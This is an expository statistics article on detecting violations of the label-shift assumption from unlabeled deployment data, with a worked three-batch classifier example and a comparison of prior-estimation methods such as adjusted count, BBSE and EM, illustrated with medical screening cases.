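# What unlabeled deployment data can and cannot reveal about label-shift violations

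## Label shift and what a monitor without labels observes

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as chest X-rays into pneumonia and no pneumonia. Its developers fit it to labeled examples, which are cases whose true class is known, and measure its errors on others they held back. Dataset shift is any difference between these examples and the cases the program classifies in use. The simplest form is label shift, also known as prior probability shift, in which the classes become more or less common but the cases within each class look the same as before. For example, more patients have flu in winter, but their coughs and fevers are much the same as those of flu patients in June.

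If label shift holds, someone with no labels for the new cases can still work out how common each class has become and correct the classifier for it. If it does not hold, the same calculation may return a wrong answer with no sign of the error. The assumption has one consequence that unlabeled data can contradict: the new inputs must be a mixture, in some proportions, of the inputs that each class produced before. Some violations break this condition, but no amount of unlabeled data will reveal the ones that don't.

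### Why the labels are late or missing

The *source data* are the labeled data from before deployment, including the part held out for measurement. The *target data* are the data the classifier receives in deployment, and they normally arrive without labels.

In breast screening, labels can take years to arrive. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated Google's mammography system in the British screening programme, which screens women every three years. A woman whose mammogram looks clear today may be found to have cancer at or before her next visit, so the retrospective part of the study used 39 months of follow-up to determine who had cancer. The team then ran the system at 12 London sites, where it read new mammograms without influencing anyone's care. When they reviewed its behavior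 after about two weeks, no follow-up outcomes existed, so they used the recall rate, the share of women whom the system would have called back for further tests. The rate was 11.3% in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, and the team made the threshold for recall stricter.

A recall rate counts predictions, though, and a high one can have several causes. More women may have cancer. The scanners may have changed, so that healthy tissue now looks suspicious to the software. Or the threshold may have been too lenient from the start.

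Besides delay, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list cost and labels that never become available. As *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out, a system's recommendation in a clinic may change what happens to the patient. Nobody then observes the outcome that would have followed without the recommendation. Automation can also remove an existing source of labels. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that signs off normal images by itself, and notes that once radiologists stop reporting those images, the hospital can no longer audit discrepancies in the reports.

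The monitor has the labeled source data, a fixed classifier, and unlabeled target inputs. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and in January it flags 5%. Since the classifier has not changed, the inputs must have. The true rate of pneumonia may not be 5%, and they suspect it is higher, because a classifier trained when the disease was rare will lean towards "no pneumonia" in doubtful cases.

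### The kinds of shift

Write *p* for the source distribution and *q* for the target distribution, *x* for the input and *y* for the true class.

- The *class prior* is the share of cases that belong to a class: p(y) in the source data and q(y) in the target data. For a disease it is the prevalence.
- The *class-conditional distribution*, p(x | y), is the distribution of inputs, or of the classifier's scores, among cases of one class.
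- Under *label shift* the class priors change, but q(x | y) = p(x | y) for every input and every class. The target distribution is then q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y).
- Under *covariate shift* the inputs change in frequency, but the probability of each class given the input does not: q(y | x) = p(y | x). The target distribution is then q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x).
- A *conditional shift* is a change in at least one class-conditional distribution: q(x | y) ≠ p(x | y) for some class. Every conditional shift violates label shift.

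Assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift can lead to different predictions for the same patient. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a cough is the only feature. In an ordinary month, a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia. During an epidemic, a much larger fraction of coughing patients have pneumonia, so p(y | x) rises, even though pneumonia causes coughs at the same rate as before. Someone who assumed covariate shift would keep using the old, low probability and miss the epidemic.

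The two assumptions can hold together in special cases. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the case in which the input determines the label with certainty. When classes overlap, as they do in most medical data, a covariate shift generally changes the class-conditional distributions, so it is also a conditional shift. Definitions of a third common term, concept drift, differ. Dolin and colleagues use it for a change in p(y | x) while the input distribution stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines concept shift as a change in both p(y | x) and p(x | y).

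### When label shift is plausible

The usual argument for assuming label shift is causal. A disease produces symptoms, and its effect on one patient does not depend on how many other people have it. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) calls predicting a cause from its effect anticausal, and gives the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 leads to the image. The mechanism that turns the class into an input is then independent of how often each class occurs, but the probability of a class given the input changes whenever those frequencies change.

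Label shift can also hold by construction. Developers sometimes discard majority-class cases at random to make training easier, an example used in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017). This changes the class's share of the data but not the distribution of features within it. The label-shift assumption is then about as safe as it can be, provided nothing else differs between the training set and the cases in use.

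The label-shift assumption is less safe in ordinary deployment, and a change of instrument is one common reason it fails. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the workstation software, with further differences in image processing and X-ray dose. They also describe an AI system that began to recall several times as many women after a software upgrade changed the sharpness of the images, a change hardly visible to the human eye. The upgrade altered the images of both cancers and healthy breasts, though the cancers themselves had not changed.

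The London deployment seems to be another such case. After three months of follow-up had supplied some labels, cancers found at screening made up 0.79% of cases, compared with 0.8% in the retrospective data, so a rise in cancer does not explain the high recall rate. Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift to a combination of factors, including newer machines and changes in the human readers' habits and in the mix of cases.

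The other common failure is harder to notice, because neither the instrument nor the definition of the disease changes. A class such as "has diabetes" includes people far beyond the diagnostic threshold and people barely over it. If the proportions of the two change, so does the class-conditional distribution. Clinicians call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate it with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing infected hospital patients with clearly uninfected controls, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly rules out infection in 97% of the uninfected. In the general population, those figures fall to 72% and 92%. At a prevalence of 10%, a positive result would be 78% likely to be right based on the study's figures, but only 50% likely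 based on those for the general population.

The spectrum effect weakens the causal argument in the cases where it would be most useful for monitoring. In many settings, prevalence changes *because* the population has moved along a continuum of severity, which changes both the prior and the class-conditional distributions. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and the test's error rates. The association is not universal, but it is common enough that "diseases cause symptoms" should not settle whether label shift holds. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes prevalence shift, a change in the prior alone; acquisition shift, a change of scanner or protocol; and manifestation shift, a change in how the disease appears in the body.

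### A small example

A hypothetical disease classifier gives each case a low, medium or high score. In the source data, 10% of cases are positive, meaning they have the disease. Three batches of 1,000 unlabeled target cases then arrive. The table gives the share of cases at each score level.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source positives | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Source negatives | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
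| All source cases (prior 0.10) | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Batch A | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Batch B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Batch C | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The first two rows form a *confusion matrix*, the table of how often each class receives each prediction in the source data. For a yes-or-no test, it reduces to *sensitivity*, the probability that a case with the disease tests positive, and *specificity*, the probability that a case without it tests negative. If only a high score counts as positive, this classifier has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. If medium scores also count, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70.

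A lemma from Lipton and colleagues lets the monitor apply these rows to the target data. A fixed classifier's score depends on the true class only through the input, so if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, the distribution of scores within each class does too, whether or not the classifier is accurate. Each score level's share of a target batch is then the average of its shares among positives and negatives, weighted by the new class priors.

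Batch A fits label shift with a positive-class prior of 0.30. If the prior is π, high scores should make up 0.70π + 0.10(1 − π) of the batch under label shift. Their observed share is 0.28, which gives π = 0.30. Low scores should make up 0.10π + 0.70(1 − π), and their observed share of 0.52 also gives π = 0.30. Medium scores should make up 0.20 whatever the prior is, and they do. With 300 positives and 700 negatives, the expected counts are 520 low, 200 medium and 280 high scores, which match batch A exactly.

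The *importance weight* of a class is its target prior divided by its source prior, q(y)/p(y). For positives it is 0.30/0.10 = 3, and for negatives 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. Weighting the source cases this way makes the source data resemble the target data, and a developer can retrain the classifier on the weighted cases. The division only makes sense if every class in the target data also occurred in the source data. The new prior also changes the probability of disease at a given score. In the source data, 44% of cases with a high score had the disease (0.07 out of 0.16). In batch A, under label shift, 75% do (0.21 out of 0.28).

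These results depend on the label-shift assumption. A monitor who assumed covariate shift instead would apply the source probabilities of disease at each score level (1.6%, 10% and 44%) to batch A. From the same 1,000 scores, they would estimate a prevalence of about 15%, half the label-shift estimate. Both calculations are correct under their assumptions. Tasche points out that nobody can infer the target priors without assuming that the target distribution inherits something from the source. Unlabeled data can still count against label shift, because label shift rules out some shares of scores across these three levels, while covariate shift is compatible with any shares.

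Real batches do not match so exactly. If the true share of medium scores is 0.20, the share in a random batch of 1,000 typically differs from it by about a percentage point, so the monitor needs a way to distinguish this random variation from a real discrepancy. A *hypothesis test* starts from a default claim about how the data arose, called the null hypothesis. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as inconsistent with it as the observed data. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is too small.

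The meaning of a rejection depends on the null hypothesis. Lipton and colleagues assume label shift and test whether the class priors have stayed the same. Batch A fails that test badly, since unchanged priors would produce about 160 high scores, give or take 12, and the batch has 280. If label shift holds, the rejection means that the disease has become more common. It is not evidence against label shift, which fits batch A perfectly. A test can cast doubt on label shift itself only if its null hypothesis is that *some* set of class priors accounts for the batch.

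Such priors are harder to find for batches B and C. In batch B, 30% of cases have a medium score, compared with 20% of positives and 20% of negatives in the source data. In batch C, 75% of cases have a low score, a larger share than even among the source negatives.

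## The condition that can be tested, and what to test it on

Batches B and C are hard to fit because label shift limits what a target batch can look like. The limit follows from the law of total probability, which holds for any data: the overall share of an outcome is the average of its shares in each subgroup, weighted by the subgroups' sizes. If *s* is the score level, then in the target data

q(s) = Σ q(s | y) q(y), summed over the classes y.

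The monitor observes the left side and neither factor on the right, because the labels are missing. Under label shift, however, q(s | y) equals p(s | y), which the labeled source data supply. The equation becomes

q(s) = Σ π(y) p(s | y), where no π(y) is negative and together they sum to one.

The *mixture condition* requires some set of weights π to satisfy this equation at every score level at once. If label shift holds, the true target priors satisfy it. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) describes the source and target data as mixtures of the same class distributions in different proportions.

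Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, write the condition in terms of importance weights. In the source data, 7% of all cases are positives with a high score and 9% are negatives with a high score. Multiplying these shares by batch A's weights, 3 for positives and 0.78 for negatives, gives 21% and 7%, which add up to the 28% the monitor observed.

### The region that label shift permits

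The three shares in a batch sum to one, so the low and high shares determine its position on a two-dimensional plot. The source positives are at low 0.10, high 0.70, and the source negatives are at low 0.70, high 0.10. Every mixture of the two lies on the line segment between these points. Batch A is on this segment, three tenths of the way from the negatives to the positives.

Each additional class adds a corner point, and the permitted region is everything between the corners. For three classes the region is a triangle, and for four or more it is the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, describe this region for predicted classes. Each column of the confusion matrix is a corner, and the region contains every set of prediction shares the classifier can produce under label shift.

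A batch can fall outside the region in two ways. Batch B is off the line. Medium scores make up 0.20 of each class, so no prior can produce the observed 0.30. Batch C is on the line, since its medium share is 0.20, but it lies beyond the negative end. The only weights that reproduce it are about −0.08 for positives and 1.08 for negatives, and prevalence can't be negative. With three classes, a batch can similarly lie off the plane through the triangle's three corners, or in that plane but outside the triangle.

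The two batches also call for different explanations. Lecestre considers *contaminated label shift*, in which part of the target data comes from outside the known classes, as when patients arrive with a disease that was absent from the source data. A fairly small amount of contamination could explain batch B. If 125 of the 1,000 cases belonged to a new group that always gets a medium score, the other 875 would fit label shift with a prior of about 0.31. Contamination is a poor explanation for batch C. High scores make up at least 10% of any mixture of the old classes and only 5% of batch C, so at least half the batch would have to be new. A modest change among the negatives would fit batch C exactly if the batch contained no positives. The negatives would need to have high scores 5% of the time instead of 10%, and low scores 75% of the time instead of 70%. This might happen in a population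 with fewer borderline healthy people.

### What a rejection establishes

Label shift implies the mixture condition, so a batch that violates the condition refutes label shift. The converse is false, as a counterexample in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) shows. If the target negatives now look exactly like positives, the condition holds with a prior of 1, even though the negative class has changed completely. A batch that passes is therefore compatible with label shift, but concluding that label shift holds requires some other evidence.

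Even a rejection is not proof, because the test has an error rate and assumes, for example, that the source cases are a fair sample of each class and that nobody has altered the classifier. A rejection also does not identify which class changed.

A rejection also does not rule out every assumption under which the prior could be estimated. Tasche describes a weaker assumption, the *invariant density ratio*, which requires only that each input keep the same relative frequency in the two classes. A finding seven times as common among positives as among negatives must stay that way. Suppose a blurrier scanner gives more cases in both classes a medium score, so that 30% of each class now get one, and the shares with low and high scores shrink in proportion. Label shift no longer holds, but the density ratio is unchanged, and a prior of about 0.31 would produce exactly batch B. The unlabeled scores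 cannot show whether the scanner or the new group of patients caused the change.

### Tests with a different null hypothesis

In work on label shift, "detection" usually means something else, such as testing whether the class priors have changed (Lecestre). The test that batch A failed, by Lipton and colleagues, also checks for a change in the priors. It compares the classifier's predictions on source and target data with a *two-sample test*, whose null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. Lipton and colleagues prove that if label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the priors are unchanged exactly when the distribution of predictions is unchanged.

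Without the label-shift assumption, only half of that result holds. A difference in the distribution of predictions still means that something has changed, but it may be the priors, the class-conditional distributions or both. Batches A, B and C all fail the test, but only A meets the mixture condition, which requires that some prior explain the batch.

Vaz and colleagues drew the same contrast and wrote that they knew of no other method for testing the assumption itself. But Lipton and colleagues outlined one in an appendix, which reweights the source data by the estimated importance weights and checks whether the result matches the target data.

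Recent tests still assume label shift. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines labeled and unlabeled data to test for a change in the class priors, on the grounds that if the class-conditional distributions are fixed, any change in the inputs must come from the priors. Someone monitoring batch B who reasoned this way would report a change in prevalence and overlook the excess of medium scores.

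Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, uses labels that arrive one at a time. The monitor fixes a correction in advance, such as a prior of 0.30 in the small example. For a case with a high score, the source data give a 44% probability of disease and the corrected figure is 75%. When the label arrives, the monitor divides the corrected probability of the observed outcome by the old one. This gives 0.75/0.44, or about 1.7, if the case is positive, and 0.25/0.56, or about 0.44, if it is negative. The monitor multiplies these ratios together as labels come in, and rejects the old probabilities once the product passes 20. If the old probabilities are right, the chance of ever rejecting them is at most 5%, however often the product is checked. Choi points out that a correction of the wrong size can still pass this test if it goes in the right direction. Passing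 does not establish label shift either, because the new probabilities only have to predict better than the old ones, whatever caused the change.

### Counting the restrictions

A summary is the function of the input on which the monitor compares source and target. In the example it is the score level. If a summary has *m* levels, m − 1 of their shares can vary freely, because the last is whatever remains. With *K* classes, K − 1 priors can vary freely. Adjusting the priors can therefore match K − 1 of the shares, and label shift fixes what is left:

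(m − 1) − (K − 1) = m − K equalities.

The condition also includes inequalities, because no prior can be negative. With three levels and two classes, the example has one equality (the medium share must be 0.20) and two inequalities (the low share must be between 0.10 and 0.70).

Economists use the same count in *over-identification tests*, which apply when a model has more equations than unknowns. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) gives a version with m equations and p unknown parameters, which leaves m − p restrictions to test. A rejection means that at least one part of the model is wrong, but doesn't show which.

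The count m − K assumes that the classes' score distributions are linearly independent, which rules out any of them being a mixture of the others. Garg and colleagues show that estimating the priors requires this assumption, since otherwise several sets of weights may fit equally well. Testing does not require it, because the test only checks whether at least one set of weights fits. Suppose there are three classes and three levels, and two classes have identical score distributions. The monitor cannot tell those two classes apart, but the permitted distributions form a segment instead of a triangle, which adds an equality to test.

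A *hard classifier*, which reports only its best guess, has as many possible predictions as there are classes. Then m = K, and if the confusion matrix is invertible, there are no equalities to check. Some set of weights always fits, so the only possible sign of a violation is a negative weight. In an example from Sipka and colleagues, a two-class classifier is right 80% of the time on each class and assigns every target case to the first class, which gives weights of 4/3 and −1/3. They report that such results are common in practice and attribute them to inconsistent estimates from limited samples. A negative weight is therefore weak evidence until the monitor has allowed for sampling error.

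This leaves little to test, and a better classifier leaves even less. If the classifier made no mistakes on the source data, each class would receive only its own prediction. Any set of prediction shares in the new data would then be a valid mixture, so the check could not detect a violation.

Batch B shows what the monitor loses by keeping only yes-or-no predictions. If only a high score counts as positive, then under label shift between 10% and 70% of predictions can be positive, and batch B has 25%. If medium scores also count, the range is 30% to 90%, and batch B has 55%. Batch B therefore passes under both definitions, while batch C fails under both because its rates, 5% and 25%, are below the ranges.

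A digit classifier with ten classes offers no equalities to test, but a simple change can fix this. If the monitor splits each predicted digit into high-confidence and low-confidence predictions, there are 20 levels and up to ten equalities to test. The medium level in the example serves the same purpose.

### Choosing the summary

If label shift holds for the inputs, it also holds for the classifier's scores. Garg and colleagues extend this result to anything computed from the inputs by a fixed rule, even one with a random element. A violation found in any such summary is therefore evidence against label shift in the inputs.

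Merging levels of a summary can hide a violation but never create one, so a finer summary can reveal violations that a coarser one misses. However, finer summaries are harder to compare in samples of realistic size.

| Summary | Changes it can expose | Changes it hides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Everything that violates the mixture condition | Only those that satisfy the condition | Too many dimensions |
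| Embeddings | Changes in appearance, including some that do not affect the score | Those in features the network discards | Many dimensions, and sensitivity to harmless changes |
| Probability scores | Changes in how clearly cases resemble each class | Those that leave the scores' distribution within each class alone | Needs enough cases across the range of scores |
| Predicted classes | Prediction shares outside the permitted range | Nearly everything else | No equalities to test |

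Testing on raw inputs is rarely practical. An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, and estimating the distribution of whole images within each class would take far more data than a hospital has. Lipton and colleagues cite work showing that two-sample tests become exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. They also compared their method with one that matches input distributions directly, which they could not run on more than about 8,000 examples.

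An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input, typically just before its final answer. Other ways to compress an input include principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and autoencoders, networks trained to compress an input and then rebuild it. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists these options and uses the internal representations and output probabilities of a pretrained classifier.

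Some evidence supports that choice. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting dataset shift on several datasets, with changes both to the inputs and to the class frequencies. Two-sample tests on data compressed by a pretrained classifier did best. But that ranking may not carry over, because these tests look for any change, including a change in the priors, which a classifier's outputs reveal very well. The mixture condition allows the priors to change, so a test of it has to find changes that no priors can explain.

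The best summary for estimating priors can be a poor one for testing label shift. Vaz and colleagues derive the error of a prior estimate and conclude that the summary should have very different averages in the two classes and vary little within each. On five real datasets, estimates based on probability scores were more accurate than those based on hard predictions in nearly every setting. In the small example, scoring low, medium and high as 0, ½ and 1, instead of recording only whether the score is high, reduces the mean squared error by about a third under their formula. This assumes a target prior of 0.30 and plentiful unlabeled data. Garg and colleagues likewise found that a method using the full probabilities can have between half and a tenth of the squared error of one using the confusion matrix, and they attribute the difference to information that the matrix discards.

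A test also needs features on which the classes do not differ. The share of medium scores is 0.20 among both positives and negatives, so it must stay at 0.20 under label shift. On its own, it carries no information about the prior, but it is the only feature that shows batch B violates label shift. A developer who optimizes a summary to separate the classes may remove this kind of feature.

### When only the summary has to be stable

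Often the monitor does not need label shift to hold for the whole input. Vaz and colleagues define *weak prior shift* as the assumption that the distribution of the summary within each class has stayed the same:

q(g(x) | y) = p(g(x) | y), where g is the summary.

Label shift implies weak prior shift for every summary, but weak prior shift can hold for one summary even when label shift fails. Suppose a new scanner adds a different border to each image, and the classifier ignores borders. Label shift fails because the images within each class have changed, but the classifier's scores within each class have not changed, so an estimate of the prior based on those scores is still correct.

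For a yes-or-no classifier, the assumption reduces to sensitivity and specificity staying the same. The adjusted count, a traditional method of estimating prevalence, corrects the share of positive predictions using only these two figures. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* explains that the method performs well under label shift because label shift keeps both figures stable. The method would work equally well if the images changed without affecting either figure.

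What to test therefore depends on what the monitor intends to do with the result:

- To estimate the prior from the scores, or to update the probability of disease at each score level, the monitor needs only the scores to be stable within each class. The scores are the right thing to test, at the level of detail the calculation uses or finer.
- To retrain a classifier on reweighted source cases, the developer needs the inputs to be stable, because the new classifier may rely on features that the old one ignored. Here an embedding is a better choice, and agreement between the scores is not much reassurance.

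A rejection on an embedding is therefore evidence against label shift, but the change may be as harmless as the new border. With enough target data, a test on a sensitive summary will detect differences too small to matter, and someone who monitors only embeddings may start ignoring the alarms. Testing the scores as well helps show whether the change has affected the quantity in use, although scores that pass the test may still have changed in a way that the mixture condition permits.

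### The price of a finer summary

Suppose the monitor replaces the three score levels with 100 narrower ones. A batch of 1,000 now has about ten cases per level, and chance will typically move each count by about three. The test now checks 98 equalities instead of one, and a real discrepancy has to stand out from the combined noise in all of them. If the violation is the same size as before and the extra levels reveal nothing more about it, a standard chi-square test needs roughly five times as many target cases to have the same 80% chance of detecting it, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The narrower levels are worth the extra cases if the violation is hidden within the broad levels, for instance if all the "high" scores have moved from 0.95 to 0.80 and still count as "high".

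The source data are usually the tighter constraint. If the held-out set has 1,000 cases and 10% are positive, only 100 cases determine the score distribution of the positives. The share of positives with a medium score, 0.20, is then uncertain by about 0.04. If the score had 100 levels, each would contain one positive on average. More unlabeled data cannot reduce this uncertainty. Vaz and colleagues prove a similar limit for estimating the prior, where the rate at which the error can shrink depends on the smaller of the labeled source sample and the unlabeled target sample.

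The held-out set need not have a realistic mix of classes. The corner points depend on each class separately, so a developer can include as many positives as negatives, provided the cases are a fair sample of their class. Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers when developers can choose which classes to label and do not know what priors to expect.

With continuous scores, the monitor doesn't have to choose levels. Vaz and colleagues require that, at every threshold, the share of target cases scoring at or below it equal a weighted average of the corresponding shares in the two source classes, with the same weights throughout. This gives an unlimited number of equalities, though neighboring thresholds provide nearly the same information.

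If monitors try several summaries and report the one that fails, each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. They should therefore choose the summaries before looking at the target batch and make the criterion stricter for each one added. Rabanser and colleagues tested each of the classifier's output probabilities separately and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests.

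### Why the training data cannot be the reference

The source class-conditional distributions have to come from cases that the classifier did not see in training. A neural network partly memorizes its training cases, and Sipka and colleagues note that this overfitting tends to make its outputs too confident. Its scores separate the classes more sharply on training cases than on new ones, even if the new cases come from the same classes.

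Suppose the rows in the example's table are the held-out results, and that on its own training cases the classifier gave high scores to 87% of positives, medium to 10% and low to 3%, with the reverse for negatives. A monitor who used the training figures would conclude that medium scores must make up 10% of any batch under label shift. Batch A, with 20%, would then raise a false alarm, because it fits label shift perfectly. If the monitor kept only yes-or-no predictions and counted high scores as positive, using the training figures would widen the permitted share of positive predictions from 10–70% to 3–87%. Batch C, with 5%, would pass, and the monitor would miss a real violation.

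Lipton and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the labeled data at random, training the classifier on one half and measuring its confusion matrix on the other. They suggest that when data are plentiful, reusing the same cases for both may be a practical shortcut for estimating the priors, though this introduces a small bias that they do not know how to quantify. The shortcut is more dangerous in a test of label shift, because the bias does not shrink as target cases accumulate but the sampling error does, so a large enough batch will fail the test because of the bias. If the deployed classifier was trained earlier on other data, the split is unnecessary and all the labeled source cases can serve as the reference. Cases used to fit any other part of the summary, such as an autoencoder or an adjustment to the scores, should likewise not be used to define the corner points.

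## Estimating the class priors and reading impossible or conflicting answers

Estimators still return class priors for a batch that violates the mixture condition. The estimate may be impossible, such as a negative prevalence, or it may depend on the method. Either result can be evidence against label shift, but only if the estimators would have agreed on a possible answer had the assumption held. Interpreting these results therefore requires knowing how each estimator works and what else can make it fail.

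### Adjusted count and the ratio estimator

The simplest estimate of prevalence is the share of target cases that the classifier calls positive. It is biased even under label shift. If a high score counts as positive, the example classifier flags 10% of a batch that contains no disease at all, because its false-positive rate is 0.10. The *adjusted count* corrects for this:

prior = (share of positive predictions − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

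For batch A this gives (0.28 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.30. The formula is old; Tasche traces it to the 1960s.

The *ratio estimator* of Vaz and colleagues replaces the yes-or-no prediction with any numerical function of the input:

prior = (target mean − mean among source negatives) / (mean among source positives − mean among source negatives).

Under label shift, the target mean must lie between the two class means. The prior for the positive class is the target mean's distance from the negative mean, divided by the distance between the two class means. Scoring low, medium and high as 0, ½ and 1 gives means of 0.80 for positives, 0.20 for negatives and 0.38 for batch A, so the estimate is (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), which is again 0.30.

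Three samples contribute to the error of this estimate: the target cases, the source positives and the source negatives. Vaz and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for it, which amounts to

variance ≈ [V/n + π² V₊/n₊ + (1 − π)² V₋/n₋] / d²,

where V, V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the function in the three samples, n, n₊ and n₋ are the sample sizes, and d is the difference between the class means. If the source rates come from 500 held-out cases per class, the adjusted count for batch A has a standard error of about 0.03, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36. In their experiments such intervals contained the true prior at least 95% of the time in every setting but one, where the figure was 94%.

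### Inverting the confusion matrix

With more than two classes there is one equation for each predicted class. Lipton and colleagues solve these equations for the importance weights and call the method *black box shift estimation*, or BBSE. For batch A, with high scores counted as positive, the equations are

0.07 w₊ + 0.09 w₋ = 0.28 and 0.03 w₊ + 0.81 w₋ = 0.72.

The coefficients are shares of all source cases. The solution is w₊ = 3 and w₋ = 0.78, as before. With two classes, each weight is the adjusted count for that class divided by its source prior. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes BBSE as a later rediscovery of the adjusted-count method. Running both on the same predictions therefore does not give a monitor two independent estimates.

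A variant uses a *soft* confusion matrix, which averages the classifier's probabilities within each true class instead of counting its predictions. This keeps some information that hard predictions discard.

### Maximum likelihood and its need for calibration

The third approach asks which priors make the observed target scores most probable. The usual way to find them is the *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm, and Garg and colleagues call the resulting estimator *maximum likelihood label shift*, or MLLS. It starts from the source prior and repeats two steps:

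1. Correct every target case's probability of disease for the current estimate of the prior, using Bayes' rule.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over the batch, and take the average as the new estimate.

In batch A, the first pass uses the source probabilities of 1.6%, 10% and 44% unchanged and returns 0.15, the same estimate as under covariate shift. Later passes return 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26, and the estimates settle at 0.30. The likelihood has no false peaks where the algorithm could get stuck.

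The method treats the classifier's probabilities as correct, so they have to be *calibrated*. Garg and colleagues use a strict definition of calibration: among source cases with the same output, the share belonging to each class must equal the classifier's probability for that class. They prove that calibration, together with the linear independence that every estimator of the priors needs, is enough for MLLS to find the true weights. They also give a two-class example where the error grows in proportion to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift.

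Suppose the example classifier reports a 70% probability of disease for high scores, when the true source figure is 44%, and reports correct probabilities for the other two score levels. Maximum likelihood then estimates batch A's prior as 0.38 instead of 0.30. The adjusted count still gives 0.30, because it uses only measured rates.

The monitor can replace each reported probability with the share of positives observed at that score level in held-out source data, which brings the estimate back to 0.30. The monitor can also keep the reported probabilities and start EM from their *average* on source data, here 0.142, instead of the true source prior of 0.10. The error in the starting point then nearly cancels the error in the probabilities, and the estimate is 0.31. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report that recent work favors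 this second method.

With correct source rates and calibrated probabilities, the estimates for the three batches are as follows.

| Estimator | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted count, high scores positive | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.083 |
| Adjusted count, medium and high scores positive | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.083 |
| Ratio estimator, scores 0, ½ and 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.083 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 |

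The second row uses the share of low scores, since all other cases count as positive. Batch B gives conflicting answers, and batch C gives an impossible one.

### Why the estimators should agree

An estimator is *Fisher consistent* if it returns exactly the right answer when given the whole population instead of a sample. Tasche adds that this property is always relative to a particular family of target distributions. He shows that both the adjusted count and maximum likelihood are Fisher consistent for the family that label shift permits.

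If two estimators are Fisher consistent under label shift, both equal the true prior in any population that satisfies label shift. If they differ in a population, it cannot satisfy label shift. In samples they will differ a little even when label shift holds, but the gap should shrink as the samples grow. Tasche similarly concludes that the label shift assumption may be wrong if the adjusted count gives significantly different results with different classifiers.

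The argument fails for an estimator that lacks the property. Tasche's counterexample is CDE-Iterate, which repeatedly adjusts the classifier's threshold to the latest estimate and then counts positive predictions. In a population that satisfies label shift exactly, it converges to 0.24 when the true prior is 0.30, and to zero when the true prior is 0.05. Someone who compared its estimate with the adjusted count would raise a false alarm, which would look more convincing with more data.

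The same caution applies to the newer method of Zhang and colleagues. It first estimates the priors from the predicted classes of the most confident target cases. It then works through the remaining cases in order of confidence, correcting each one and updating the estimate. Finally, it counts the most probable class of every case. They report that it beats EM on standard sets of digits and small photographs. But counting most probable classes does not recover the prior when the classes overlap. In batch A, only the high scores have a corrected probability above one half, so even with perfect corrections the count would be 0.28. The method may well be the better estimator for an accurate classifier, but a gap between its estimate and the adjusted count is weak evidence about label shift.

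### Impossible answers

Batch C lies outside the region that label shift permits. Its high share gives (0.05 − 0.10)/0.60 = −0.083, and its low share gives the same number, (0.75 − 0.70)/(0.10 − 0.70). The positives would need an importance weight of −0.83.

Whether the observed high share of 0.05 counts against label shift depends on the sampling error. The smallest high share that label shift permits is 0.10, when the batch contains no positives. In a batch of 1,000 negatives, the share has a standard error of about 0.0095, so 0.05 is 5.3 standard errors too low. That calculation treats the false-positive rate as known. If the rate is estimated from 500 source negatives, the standard error of the difference is 0.016 and the discrepancy falls to about 3.0 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a share this low about once in 800 batches.

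The share of low scores gives the same estimate but is weaker evidence. A share near 0.70 varies more than one near 0.10, so the excess of low scores is only 3.5 standard errors with known rates and 2.0 with 500 cases per class. Each end of the scale is worth checking separately.

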